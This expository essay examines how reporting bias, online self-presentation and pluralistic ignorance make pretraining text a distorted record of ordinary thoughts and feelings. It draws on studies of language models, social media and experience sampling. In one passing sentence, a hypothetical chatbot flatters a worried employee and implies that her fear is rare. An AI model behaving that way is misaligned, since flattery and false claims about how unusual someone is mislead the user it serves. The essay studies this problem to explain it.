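A model's style may also be closer to some people's than to others'. In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared more than 150,000 college admissions essays with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. Most of the human essays came from Latino Californians who applied to the state's public universities in 2016–17. The rest came from applicants to a selective private university's engineering school. The researchers measured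 76 features with a program that counts punctuation and kinds of words.

The models' essays used more long words than the applicants' essays and varied less on many features. Of the 37 features that differed with parents' education, GPT-4 was closer to applicants with a college-educated parent on 76% in the public sample and 78% in the private one. It was also usually closer to applicants from neighbourhoods where friendships between richer and poorer people are common. The results for gender were less consistent and depended on the method of comparison.

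The models' similarity to privileged applicants doesn't establish that they learned to write from privileged people. A model that uses longer words than any group of applicants will come out closest to the group that uses the longest ones, wherever it learned to use them. Alvero and colleagues stress that the models' style doesn't represent any particular group, and that the models differed more from people in general than the groups of applicants did from each other. The study also had no base models, so post-training could explain much of the result.

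### From tidy prose to tidy minds

A model trained on orderly prose does not necessarily learn that human thought is orderly. The same person can write a formal report in the morning and ramble to a friend at lunch, so a model that has learned how both registers work need not link formal writing with a tidier mind.

Style can also be a misleading sign of how clearly someone was thinking. A carefully edited memoir may describe years of confusion, and someone who knows the way to the station may still say, "Left, no, sorry, right at the, um, church." That hesitation comes from speaking in real time, and a model would be wrong to take it for muddled thinking.

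Editing is a better reason for concern. If authors usually delete their first attempts, a model's training text will contain many more conclusions than changes of mind, and the model will have to learn about indecision largely from people who describe it afterwards. It could then overestimate how decided people typically are. To test this, an experimenter could give a base model two accounts of the same decision, a transcript and a polished essay, and ask how sure the person had been at the start. If the model consistently rated the essayist as surer, it would be mistaking the essay's polish for the writer's initial certainty.

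Pretraining corpora contain enormous amounts of informal language. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to sort a large collection of English web text by register. They found about 314 billion tokens of discussion, such as forum threads, and 32 billion tokens of speech, such as interviews. The speech is only about 1% of the total for the main registers, but it is still about two thousand times the size of the Spoken BNC2014. A large model could learn a great deal from this much text about hesitation and half-formed opinions. Fiction can also help because, although its grammar differs greatly from that of conversation, it includes unspoken thoughts that a perfect transcript would miss.

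Interviews and forum posts still aren't a substitute for recordings of everyday talk at home. Interviewees know that strangers will hear them, and people who post in forums usually have a question or an argument they consider worth posting. On Biber's main dimension, interviews score between 15 and 20, about halfway between general fiction and conversation.

Developers also have a reason to use less of this material. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different mixtures of registers and gave them nine standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. Replacing some of the instructions, informational text and opinion with discussion or speech lowered the average score. Training on narratives improved performance on questions about social situations but not on science questions. None of the tests measured knowledge of what people are like when they are unsure of themselves, so a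 developer who relied on the average score could cut the most talk-like text without noticing any resulting loss of knowledge about people.

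## What happens to the ordinary things that people do not bother to say?

Even a complete transcript of everyday conversation would leave out much of everyday life. When the worried employee tells her partner about her day, she doesn't mention breathing, blinking or getting to work on time, because her partner assumes all of that, but she may well mention getting there late.

Gordon and Van Durme measured reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by looking up phrases in Google's counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People wrote about someone's head roughly a thousand times as often as about someone's gallbladder, although nearly everyone has both.

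Crashes show how large the distortion can get, because mentions can be compared with official statistics. The United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text mentioned car crashes 1.7 million times and plane crashes 604,000 times, or about 0.4 mentions per car crash and 7,300 per plane crash. Each plane crash therefore got roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as each car crash. This ratio is very approximate because the text covers more than one year and one country, but differences between years and countries could hardly account for a gap that size.

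Taking such a record at face value can lead to absurd conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme recount that Cyc, a database of common knowledge that engineers built largely by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in the database were famous.

### Why people leave out the obvious

Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias mainly through the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 maxim of quantity, which is that people should say as much as their listeners need and no more. We say "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs", because listeners already assume two.

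People also prefer to talk about what interests or matters to them. Reports of a forest fire give the number of people killed, but seldom the number of chipmunks. People don't mention trivial facts, even unusual ones such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. The bias is therefore hard to correct with a simple rule, because something that text hardly ever mentions may be universal, unimportant or rare.

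Omitted facts still leave traces. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. A model that learned from clues like these could recover facts that people almost never state.

Early models were uneven at correcting for what people leave unsaid. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs after openings such as "The person is" with American statistics on how often people do each thing in a lifetime. The models came closer to those statistics than raw counts from web text did on blinking and eating, but did worse on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated deaths even more than the web did, and BERT's highest-scoring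 continuation of "The person is" was "killed". Overall, the models' scores were further from real life than the raw counts.

But as Shwartz and Choi acknowledge, a next-word score doesn't estimate how often something happens. "Killed" may simply be a good prediction of what people write. To find out whether a model also has more accurate information about how often things happen, researchers need to ask it what is typical.

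### The colour of bananas

Colour became the standard test because people can easily say what colour things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with counts from Google Books, where "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". As Grice's maxim would predict, books named a colour in only 5.6% of their references to objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but in 20.3% of references to things like shirts and cars, which can be any colour.

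The researchers then had 14 language models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". They tried several wordings and counted each model's best result for each object. On objects with one typical colour, the best version of RoBERTa chose the right one 42.9% of the time and the best GPT-2 40.4%. Choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in Google Books gives 43.9%. The models' answers were also closer to the proportions in text than to people's ratings, so the bias had carried over. Models also trained on images were less affected.

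A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They used a single wording, "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after five worked examples. The results for objects with one typical colour were as follows, with the correlations taken from the five-example version:

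| Model and approximate number of parameters | Right without examples | Right with five examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
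| PaLM, 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As GPT-3 grew, it at first matched both the books and people more closely. The largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM matched people better than they matched the books. PaLM was a base model, so post-training can't explain its improvement. Liu and colleagues caution that they counted only phrases of two or three words. A large model might have remembered longer passages that state an object's usual colour, while smaller models did not.

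The five examples raised the largest PaLM's accuracy from 53% to 81%. They can't have taught it the colours of nearly 200 other objects, so they must have clarified what kind of answer to give. The model had learned more about typical colours than its first answers suggested.

The colour experiments therefore support the limited claim that a larger model, if it predicts text better, should also reproduce people's omissions more faithfully, because its size doesn't change what people write. It may still predict green bananas in a story while correctly answering that most bananas are yellow. Its reply to a user who confides a worry could likewise reflect how often people write about something rather than how often it happens.

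### Unlikely is harder than impossible

Language models are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at telling possible events from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. For pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the sensible version a higher probability 93–98% of the time. For pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible, they gave the likelier one a higher probability only 74–84% of the time, while human ratings favoured it in 95% of pairs. Larger models did better on these pairs, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, scored well below people.

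*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on a harder version, with pairs in which the impossible sentence contained a word that suited the topic. In one pair, an explorer gave a car a parking ticket, which is odd but possible, or a brake gave the car a parking ticket, which is impossible. No model did better than chance. In a separate series of ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised accuracy above chance. The models evidently relied in part on which words tend to go together, as "brake" and "car" do.

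These scores have the same weakness as those for "The person is". Nobody is likely to write either parking-ticket sentence, so a low probability for the explorer doesn't prove that a model treats an explorer as less able to write tickets than a brake. But the results do suggest caution about inner life. Almost any thought could occur to someone, so judging a user depends on how many people have that thought.

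### Common, characteristic and striking

Text also contains many general statements about what things are like, such as "Ducks lay eggs" or "People hate being criticised", which linguists call generics. Generics give no numbers and can be a poor guide to how common something is. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. Having a mane, unlike being male, sets lions apart from other animals. If people describe one another in the same way, text will contain more statements about what makes a group distinctive than about what most of its members share.

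In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can separate how common a property is from how striking it is. They gave 12 post-trained models 84 generics that psychologists had already shown to people, and 732 more that occur naturally in text. For each generic, they asked how likely a member of the group was to have the property, on a scale from 0 to 100. They asked separately how alarming, dangerous or noteworthy it would be to learn that a member had it.

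Larger models generally came closer to people's estimates of how common a property is. On the 64 statements from the psychologists' set that describe a feature, the correlation with the average human estimate ranged from 0.38 to 0.79 for six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.74 to 0.84 for four larger models. It was about 0.85 for two recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Some of this difference may come from training methods rather than size. The gains were smaller within a single model family, from 0.65 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.75 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5.

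The noteworthiness ratings differed too. Nearly all the models rated rare properties as more striking than common ones. But the smaller models rated most properties as mildly striking, however common, while the larger models rated common properties as clearly unremarkable. A model that rates nearly everything as a little noteworthy might well rate a user's ordinary worry the same way, but few of the statements concerned people and none concerned a user.

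A model can also agree with people about how common something is and still be wrong. The psychologists' set includes some properties that are characteristic of a kind although only a minority of its members have them. Laying eggs is one such property of ducks, since drakes and ducklings don't lay them. People estimated on average that 69% of members had these properties. A model that matched the human answers perfectly would repeat that overestimate.

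*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) found a similar preference for things worth saying. It used models to simulate groups of people judging whether statements were common sense. Gemini Pro 1.0, now an old model, gave abstract statements such as "Our greatest misfortunes come to us from ourselves" higher scores than statements about everyday reality, such as that people dry off at the end of a shower. Its ratings differed from people's in this respect. Writers often repeat aphorisms about misfortune but rarely have reason to mention drying off after a shower.

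Even current models can overlook an unstated fact that they know. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems with conspicuous but irrelevant details, such as numbers. For example, someone who wants a car washed has to take the car, however short the walk is. Models often missed such requirements, and they made more mistakes when there were more irrelevant numbers. When the researchers retested some of the failures without the original framing of the task, the models could often supply the missing fact.

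### Can pictures fill the gap?

Images helped with colour because a photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it. But models learn to interpret photographs partly from captions, and people leave things out of captions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, describe where things are relative to each other. Across 32 models trained on different amounts of this data, more data and more parameters didn't improve performance on questions about position or about what happens before and after an event. Counting improved, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy at any realistic scale.

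Commercial models from 2024 did much better on most of these questions. GPT-4o scored 95% on questions about before and after, and OpenAI's o1 scored 97%. Their developers don't disclose the training data, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better captions. GPT-4o still did slightly worse than chance on questions about what an object in a picture is not.

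Kamath and colleagues then asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, two captions contained a negation and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People had noticed or could work out a good deal that they hadn't thought worth writing down. When asked only for longer captions, people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

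### From bananas to passing thoughts

A banana's colour is unusually easy to recover from text. Besides the many photographs, there are lemons to compare it with, paint colours named after bananas, and recipes that warn against using green ones. There are also only 11 possible answers, and a model only has to find the most common one. Judging how unusual a user is would be harder, because the model would need to estimate whether a thought occurs to 5% of people or 60%. Photographs don't show what someone was thinking, and the person may have forgotten it by the evening.

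Some thoughts leave indirect evidence. Someone who writes "For once I didn't replay the whole conversation on the way home" implies that she usually does. Jokes about checking the oven twice work only if readers have worried about their own ovens. A large model could learn from such remarks much as it might learn about legs and broken glasses.

This works only when writers expect readers to recognise the experience. Grice's maxim explains why people don't announce that they have two legs, which everyone already knows, but the employee keeps quiet about her worry because she thinks her colleagues don't share it. If many people have a thought and each believes it is unusual, they won't take it for granted in their writing, and a model will have few of the usual clues to learn from. Dull thoughts can leave even less evidence. A person who wonders for a second whether a cloud looks like a shoe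 isn't hiding anything, but has no reason to mention it, even indirectly.

There is little direct evidence on how well models estimate mental states. Shwartz and Choi's result for "thinking" concerns a mental act, but it comes from small, early models and doesn't cover what people think. Keough's depression simulations are more direct evidence, because the questionnaire covers mood, interest, self-worth and concentration. For every demographic group that Keough could compare with national data, the simulated scores averaged 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale, where American adults average about 3. The excess was smaller when compared with more recent national data, which show more depression, but it remained for every group.

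Reporting bias is only one possible cause of that excess. Depression is among the most discussed mental states, and a model can learn about it from clinical guides and national surveys, which don't exist for idle thoughts about clouds.

No one appears to have published a test that compares models' estimates of how common ordinary passing thoughts are with results from experience sampling, in which researchers ask people at random moments what is on their minds. Such a test would be most informative if it included both experiences with familiar names, such as worry and daydreaming, and ones that people seldom name. A model that did well only on the first group would probably have learned from what people write about inner life without being able to infer the rest.

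## How far does what people post depart from what they think and feel?

People leave thoughts out of their writing because the thoughts are dull, but also because of who might read them. A worried employee may tell her partner that her colleagues will find her out, tell her sister that work is busy, and post on a professional networking site that she is excited about a new project. All three statements can be true, and each suits its audience, but only the networking post is public.

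Sociologists use the term self-presentation for the way people select and shape what they show of themselves to an audience. In the 1950s Erving Goffman compared it to theatre. People perform on a front stage, where an audience can see them, and relax on a back stage, where it can't. A waiter may be patient in the dining room and swear about the same customers in the kitchen. His patience may be sincere, but someone who saw waiters only in dining rooms would get a misleading impression of them. Public text comes mostly from the front stage, so it can mislead in the same way.

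### Writing for readers one can't see

People who post online can't see who is reading, so they have to guess. In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) use the term "imagined audience" for the readers a writer has in mind. They asked Twitter users questions such as "Who do you imagine reading your tweets?" and received 226 answers from 181 people. Some pictured friends or fans, and others pictured an ideal reader, usually someone much like themselves. A few insisted that they tweeted only to themselves, although they all had followers. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, so it shows the variety of imagined audiences but not how common each one is.

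The audience people imagine affects what they mention and how they put it. The employee can joke about her worry without explanation if she pictures readers who share it, but she will probably not mention it if she pictures her manager reading.

Marwick and boyd's paper also describes context collapse, which happens when a site brings together audiences that a person would normally meet separately, such as friends, parents and employers. She can present herself differently at a job interview and at dinner, but on the site everyone reads the same post. Marwick and boyd report that people avoid many topics on Twitter for this reason. In a passage that InterPARES Trust, an archives research project, quotes from their paper, they add that privacy settings don't solve the problem, since even a private account can gather people whom its owner would normally keep apart.

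Having several audiences discourages posts about awkward subjects most. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that any one audience has a 98% chance of accepting a post about the weather and an 80% chance of accepting one about self-doubt. The chance that four independent audiences will all accept the post is 92% for the weather (0.98⁴) and 41% for self-doubt (0.80⁴). A writer who wants to avoid offending or alarming anyone will therefore post about the weather more than twice as often, even if she thinks about both equally often.

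The web crawls that supply pretraining corpora leave out most of Twitter but include personal websites, which seem to be at least as guarded as Twitter. Marwick and boyd cite earlier research that found personal homepages were highly managed and that their owners thought of them as public even when writing for friends or family.

### Better parties and worse arguments

Posts about drinking are a simple example of favourable self-display. *Dealing with Alcohol-Related Posts on Social Media* summarises research in which these posts showed people enjoying themselves and drew approving responses, while hangovers, fights and harassment hardly appeared. This imbalance can arise even if every post is honest, because people take more photographs at the party than on the following morning.

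Politics and online quarrels make people look worse than they are. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror in a 2024 review, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*. They argue that the norms people see online are often more extreme than those offline, which leads people to misjudge what others think. Van Bavel blames a very small group of highly active users in his essay *Are a few people ruining the internet for the rest of us?* He writes that people online seem as furious about a television finale as about serious matters, but that most people don't feel that way.

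In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared Americans' guesses about toxic posting with data from Reddit. They counted a comment as severely toxic if Google's Perspective software predicted that nine in ten readers would find it hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one such comment, but the average guess across three surveys of 1,090 American adults was 41%. The accounts that did so also wrote 33.3% of everything on the site, toxic or not, about 16 times as much per account as the rest.

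In one survey, 185 participants did well at sorting 20 real comments into toxic and non-toxic, which suggests they understood the definition, yet all but eight overestimated the number of toxic accounts. In another, participants guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of the content, which was close, and that they made up 38% of all accounts, which was 12 times too high. They had mistaken a share of the text for a share of the people. A model that learns from the text alone could easily make the same mistake.

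The 3.1% figure depends on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. If a comment counts as toxic when only half of readers would object, 33.1% of accounts posted at least one. Prolific users also have more chances to post one. If every comment had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being toxic, someone who wrote ten comments would have a 0.5% chance of posting at least one toxic comment, and someone who wrote a thousand would have a 39% chance. So these accounts may post more than the rest without being much more toxic per comment. Either way, their share of the text is far larger than their share of accounts.

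Readers can also see more anger in a post than its author felt. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were around the time they tweeted, then asked other people to judge the outrage in those tweets. The observers inferred more outrage than the users reported. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated data in three of the five studies, but reproduced all the effects after correcting it. The users may have exaggerated their outrage for effect, or the observers may have read too much into the tweets. The experiment couldn't fully separate these explanations, though its initial data suggested that exaggeration couldn't explain the whole difference.

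### Frank distress under another name

Some people say more online than they would to anyone they know. In 2004 the psychologist John Suler called this the online disinhibition effect, which includes both hostility and unusual openness. He attributed it to several features of online life, including that other people don't know who is writing, can't see the writer, and may not answer for hours. Lee and colleagues also suggest that anonymity makes it easier to express socially undesirable views, so anonymity can encourage both insults and confessions.

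Many people who want to confess something use a throwaway account, which they create for a single sensitive post and then abandon. This avoids context collapse, because an employee's manager may read the post without knowing who wrote it. Reddit also has forums where people unburden themselves, such as r/offmychest, and others for people with a particular condition or history, such as r/OCD and r/raisedbynarcissists.

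Anonymity removes much of the shame that keeps such thoughts out of public text, but it doesn't produce a random sample of them. Someone who had a decent week has little reason to visit an advice forum, and those who do post there write mostly at particular moments. The employee might write at two in the morning that she is a fraud and will be sacked by Christmas, though on a typical day the worry passes in a few minutes. A reader would overestimate her confidence from her professional profile alone and her desperation from the forum post alone.

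Readers then tend to overestimate the distress. Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, asked 201 Americans to read 20 short accounts of real experiences, either negative or neutral, and rate what the writers had felt. Compared with the writers' own ratings, the readers overestimated negative emotions by about half a standard deviation but showed no clear bias on positive ones. In a larger study, 1,219 Israelis watched videos of people telling stories from their lives, and again overestimated negative emotions much more than positive ones. The gap was smaller between romantic partners than between strangers.

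Genzer and colleagues treat writers' ratings of their own feelings as accurate, though the writers may have understated what they felt. If readers really do exaggerate writers' feelings, forum replies will contain the same error. Models learn from replies such as "that sounds devastating," which describe what a stranger imagined the writer felt.

### Why people think their troubles are unusual

If people hide their bad moments more than their good ones, others should underestimate how common the bad moments are. *Misery has more company than people think* (Jordan and colleagues, 2011) tested this in four studies. In the first, participants described their emotional experiences and reported that the negative ones had been more private or hidden than the positive ones. Jordan and colleagues then asked people how many of their peers had had common experiences from these reports. People underestimated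 the numbers for negative experiences but not for positive ones.

In the next study, participants judged the emotions of peers they knew well, and researchers compared these judgements with the peers' own reports. Participants again underestimated negative emotions, and this time they also overestimated positive ones. Part of the error was related to how much more the peers said they suppressed negative emotions than positive ones. In the last study, people who gave lower estimates of others' negative experiences were lonelier, ruminated more and were less satisfied with life. Causation could run in either direction, since people confide in lonely people less often.

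According to Time's *Misery Has More Company Than You Think, Especially on Facebook*, the envy people feel when reading Facebook inspired research on how they underestimate others' unhappiness, though the research didn't address Facebook directly. Even close friends, who can see one another's faces, made this error. A stranger who reads only what people post has much less information.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately share a state that each believes is unusual. Suppose 60 of 100 employees fear being found out, but only three of them ever say so at work. If everyone takes silence to mean confidence, each of the 60 will conclude that she belongs to a tiny minority. The chatbot that praised the employee's self-awareness also wrongly implied that few people shared her fear.

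People who do write about their work may state the false belief outright, as in "everyone else here seems to know what they're doing", and a model learns from such sentences too.

*The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), a replication of two of the four studies with the analysis registered in advance, complicates the result. As its full title indicates, it distinguishes underestimating how many people have an emotional experience from overestimating how intense it is. Genzer and colleagues' results fit this distinction, because their readers judged the strength of feelings that somebody had already described. A person can therefore think that few colleagues feel like frauds and also that those who do must be in a terrible state. That combination would especially mislead a model judging a user, because it makes an ordinary worry look both rare and grave.

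Pluralistic ignorance also applies to admirable feelings. *Beyond Personal Empathy* found that respondents may underestimate how many people in their own communities empathize with those who experienced a war differently. People who feared that others were monitoring what they said about the war were more likely to see their own empathy as exceptional. The correlations were modest, about 0.2 to 0.26, but they fit the idea that people who can't speak freely have trouble finding out that others agree with them.

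Lee and colleagues told half of the 611 Americans in an experiment how few accounts produce most harmful content. Those participants were then less likely to underestimate how many other Americans wanted less of such content. Their general cynicism about people didn't change.

### How much of a person survives in their posts

Some evidence suggests that people present themselves online much as they are. In about 2010, psychologists in Germany and the United States tested whether social media profiles showed people as they were or as they wished to be. They saved the profiles of 236 users aged 17 to 22 before mentioning the subject, so that nobody could edit their profile first. They measured each owner's personality with questionnaires, which in the American group included reports from four friends, and asked the owners to describe their ideal selves. Nine or ten research assistants then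 rated each owner from the profile alone.

The assistants' average impressions correlated with the owners' actual personalities at 0.41 for openness to experience, 0.39 for extraversion, 0.27 for conscientiousness and 0.22 for agreeableness. Once the researchers had accounted for actual personality, the owners' ideal selves barely predicted the impressions. *Tell Me About Your (Facebook) Self* also found that 456 university students, judging five real profiles as a recruiter might, could generally infer the owners' personalities.

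Observers had the most trouble judging neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, which is the trait closest to the employee's private worry. The correlation was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero with this sample. The researchers point out that strangers also have trouble judging this trait when they meet someone in person.

A correlation also shows only that observers can tell people apart. If every profile made its owner look more cheerful by the same amount, so that

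impression = actual cheerfulness + constant,

observers would still put the owners in the right order, and the correlation wouldn't change at all. The researchers also rescaled the data in each country to a common average, which removes any shift of this kind. Their finding is therefore compatible with Jordan's. Facebook can reveal which of two students is the more outgoing and still leave both of them thinking that everyone else is having a better time. A base rate depends on the average, which these correlations can't measure.

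Author identification gives the strongest evidence that people leave traces of themselves in public writing. In *Project Hyperion Part I*, the blogger philosophybear describes LUAR, a classifier that learns mainly from style. When LUAR ranked 100,000 Reddit users as possible authors of a new sample, the right person was in the top eight 65% of the time. But philosophybear notes that such traces can, like a fingerprint, identify a person without revealing anything about their character.

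To test whether writing style reveals more than who the writer is, philosophybear tried to predict which forums people used from what they had written in other forums, with about 300 people from most forums. Given one r/OCD user and one user of a general chat forum, the method correctly picked the r/OCD user 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 70% against users of a depression forum and 68% against users of an anxiety forum. The method couldn't tell users of the Melbourne forum from users of the Sydney one. People's concerns evidently do show, to some extent, in how they write about other things.

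Accuracy of 85% on pairs is still far from enough to tell what a given person thinks. It allows a cut-off that catches roughly 77% of a group's members while wrongly picking out roughly 23% of everyone else. If 2% of a population belonged to such a group, only about one in 16 of the people picked out would be a member. Philosophybear also failed to detect Reddit users' personality types, perhaps because users had assigned the types to themselves, or because the median comment was only 21 words long.

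Predicting personality from the books of 199 English authors born between 1830 and 1880 worked far better. But the personality scores came from Claude, which had presumably been trained on the books. philosophybear acknowledges that the method may partly have matched the prose to the reputation it had earned its author. These experiments also gathered many passages by each person. In a pretraining corpus, one person's comments are usually scattered among unrelated documents with nothing to connect them, so a model has less chance to learn the thoughts and feelings behind any single comment.

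### What a reader of all this text could recover

Someone who read the entire public web would know that people fear being found out at work, how the fear feels on a bad night, what tends to set it off, and which remarks from a friend help. She would learn much of this from anonymous forums and little of it from professional websites. She could also learn how people differ, and that someone with a cheerful profile may still be having a miserable week.

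She would have much more trouble with proportions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of employees have the worry. Among pages where people describe how they are getting on at work, 5% of those under a real name admit to it, compared with 95% of posts in an advice forum. If *f* is the forum's share of these pages, then:

share of pages that admit the worry = 0.95*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)

When the forum supplies 10% of the pages, people admit the worry on 14% of all pages, about half the true figure. When it supplies 28%, the share happens to match the true figure. When it supplies 60%, the share rises to 59%, which makes the worry look nearly twice as common as it is. Confessional forums can therefore correct the underestimate left by more polished posts or turn it into an overestimate, depending on how many of their posts get past a developer's filters.

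People often ask on forums whether they are the only one who feels a certain way, and others reply that they feel it too. A model trained on the whole thread can learn that the first writer was not alone. It still can't work out what percentage of people share the feeling, because most people who don't share it scroll past without replying.

Models don't always overestimate how happy others are, as people tend to. Keough's simulated Americans were more depressed than real ones. Even a model that gets the average right could misjudge the employee when she mentions her worry in a private chat. She will seem unusually candid if the model treats her message like a professional profile, or unusually distressed if it treats it like a post from an advice forum.

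## What is ordinary inner life like when it is sampled directly?

People write professional profiles and forum posts after the event, when they have had time to decide what they felt. In experience sampling, psychologists interrupt people at random moments to find out what is going on in their minds. Dull moments therefore appear in proportion to how often they occur, and people don't need a reason to mention them.

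### A beep, a note and an interview

The most painstaking sampling method is Descriptive Experience Sampling, developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. A participant carries a beeper for about three hours of an ordinary day and hears six beeps through an earphone. After each one, she jots down whatever was in her experience in the last instant before it sounded. Within 24 hours, she discusses her notes with one or more interviewers. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, they always start by asking what, if anything, was present at the moment of the beep. They don't ask about images or inner speech unless she has described something of the kind.

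She repeats the whole procedure over several days, usually between four and ten, because people are bad at it to begin with. As Hurlburt (2018) explains in *On Investigating Inner Experience*, beginners report being startled by the beep, which happened too late, or having been grumpy all day, which isn't a moment at all. Others say that they always talk to themselves. Researchers therefore throw away the first day's samples. For the rest, at least two people who attended the interview judge independently what each sample contains, and the frequency of an experience is simply

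samples that contain it / all samples.

Hurlburt and his colleagues have found five kinds of experience that are common in many people. Four of these are inner speaking, which is silently talking to oneself in one's own voice; inner seeing, which is seeing something imaginary; feeling, which is experiencing an emotion; and sensory awareness, which is attending to a sensation for its own sake.

The fifth, unsymbolized thinking, is the least familiar. It is a definite thought without words, pictures or any other symbols. *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* (Gregory, 2018) repeats the example of a man called Benito, who was watching two men carry bricks on a building site and wondering whether they would drop them. He wasn't saying this to himself or picturing falling bricks. Gregory, a philosopher, calls the phenomenon intriguing "if real".

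Most samples of inner experience are mundane. In *What goes on in the resting-state?*, Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2015) used beeps to sample the inner experience of five young adults in Berlin, first in their everyday lives and then while they lay in a brain scanner with nothing to do. At one beep in the scanner, Jack was rubbing a piece of fabric with his thumb and noticing how it snagged. At another, Otto was saying inwardly that he had just turned 30, without knowing why or to whom. Neither seems likely to post about such a moment online.

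### What people believe about their own minds

Interviewing people about single moments takes a lot of work, so Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, tried a questionnaire. They asked 260 psychology students to mark how much of their inner experience took each of the five forms, on a line from "never" to "always" or from "none" to "all". The table compares the average marks with samples from an earlier study by Heavey and Hurlburt and from the everyday lives of the five people in Berlin.

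| Experience | Students' own estimates | Earlier sampling study | Five people in Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner speaking | 68% | 26% | 18% |
| Inner seeing | 66% | 34% | 25% |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Feeling | 74% | 26% | 29% |
| Sensory awareness | 62% | 22% | 66% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several of these experiences can occur at once. Heavey and colleagues give the earlier figure for inner speaking as 28% in one place, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

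The students were not the people sampled in the earlier study, so the gap is only suggestive. Students who marked a line two-thirds of the way to "always" may not have meant two-thirds of all moments, and one question described inner speech as "thinking in words", which is broader than talking to oneself. The students' estimates were also higher than the frequencies in the earlier study for all five experiences, so part of the gap may come from a general tendency to mark well along any line that starts at "never".

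The Berlin study compared estimates and samples from the same people, but it had only five participants. Before their training, they rested in the scanner for five minutes and then estimated how much of that time they had spent in inner language. Their estimates averaged 53%, but inner speaking appeared in 29% of the samples they later gave in the scanner. Four of the five had guessed too high. The fifth, Susan, had guessed 20%, but inner speaking appeared in 39% of her samples.

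Jane's estimate of how often she talked to herself was the least accurate. She put it at 90% of the time on one questionnaire and 95% on another. Words appeared in 14% of her everyday samples and 25% of those taken in the scanner, even counting words she had merely heard in her head or half formed. In one everyday sample with words, she was waiting for an underground train, listening to children chatter and writing a sentence while saying its words inwardly. Much more often she was absorbed in a sound or a colour, or was thinking without words, as when she wondered how students on a master's programme choose a thesis.

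Jane gave only about a dozen everyday samples, too few to measure exactly how often words were present. But if they had been present in 90% of her moments, the chance of finding them in just two of twelve samples would be less than one in a hundred million. Her original belief was wrong, unless the interviews distorted what she reported.

### Can anyone report this accurately?

Hurlburt's interviews might have distorted his findings. In *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) report a concern that long, repeated interviews change the experiences people describe. They also point out that an earlier beeper study found an interior monologue in about three-quarters of samples, compared with 20–25% in Hurlburt's.

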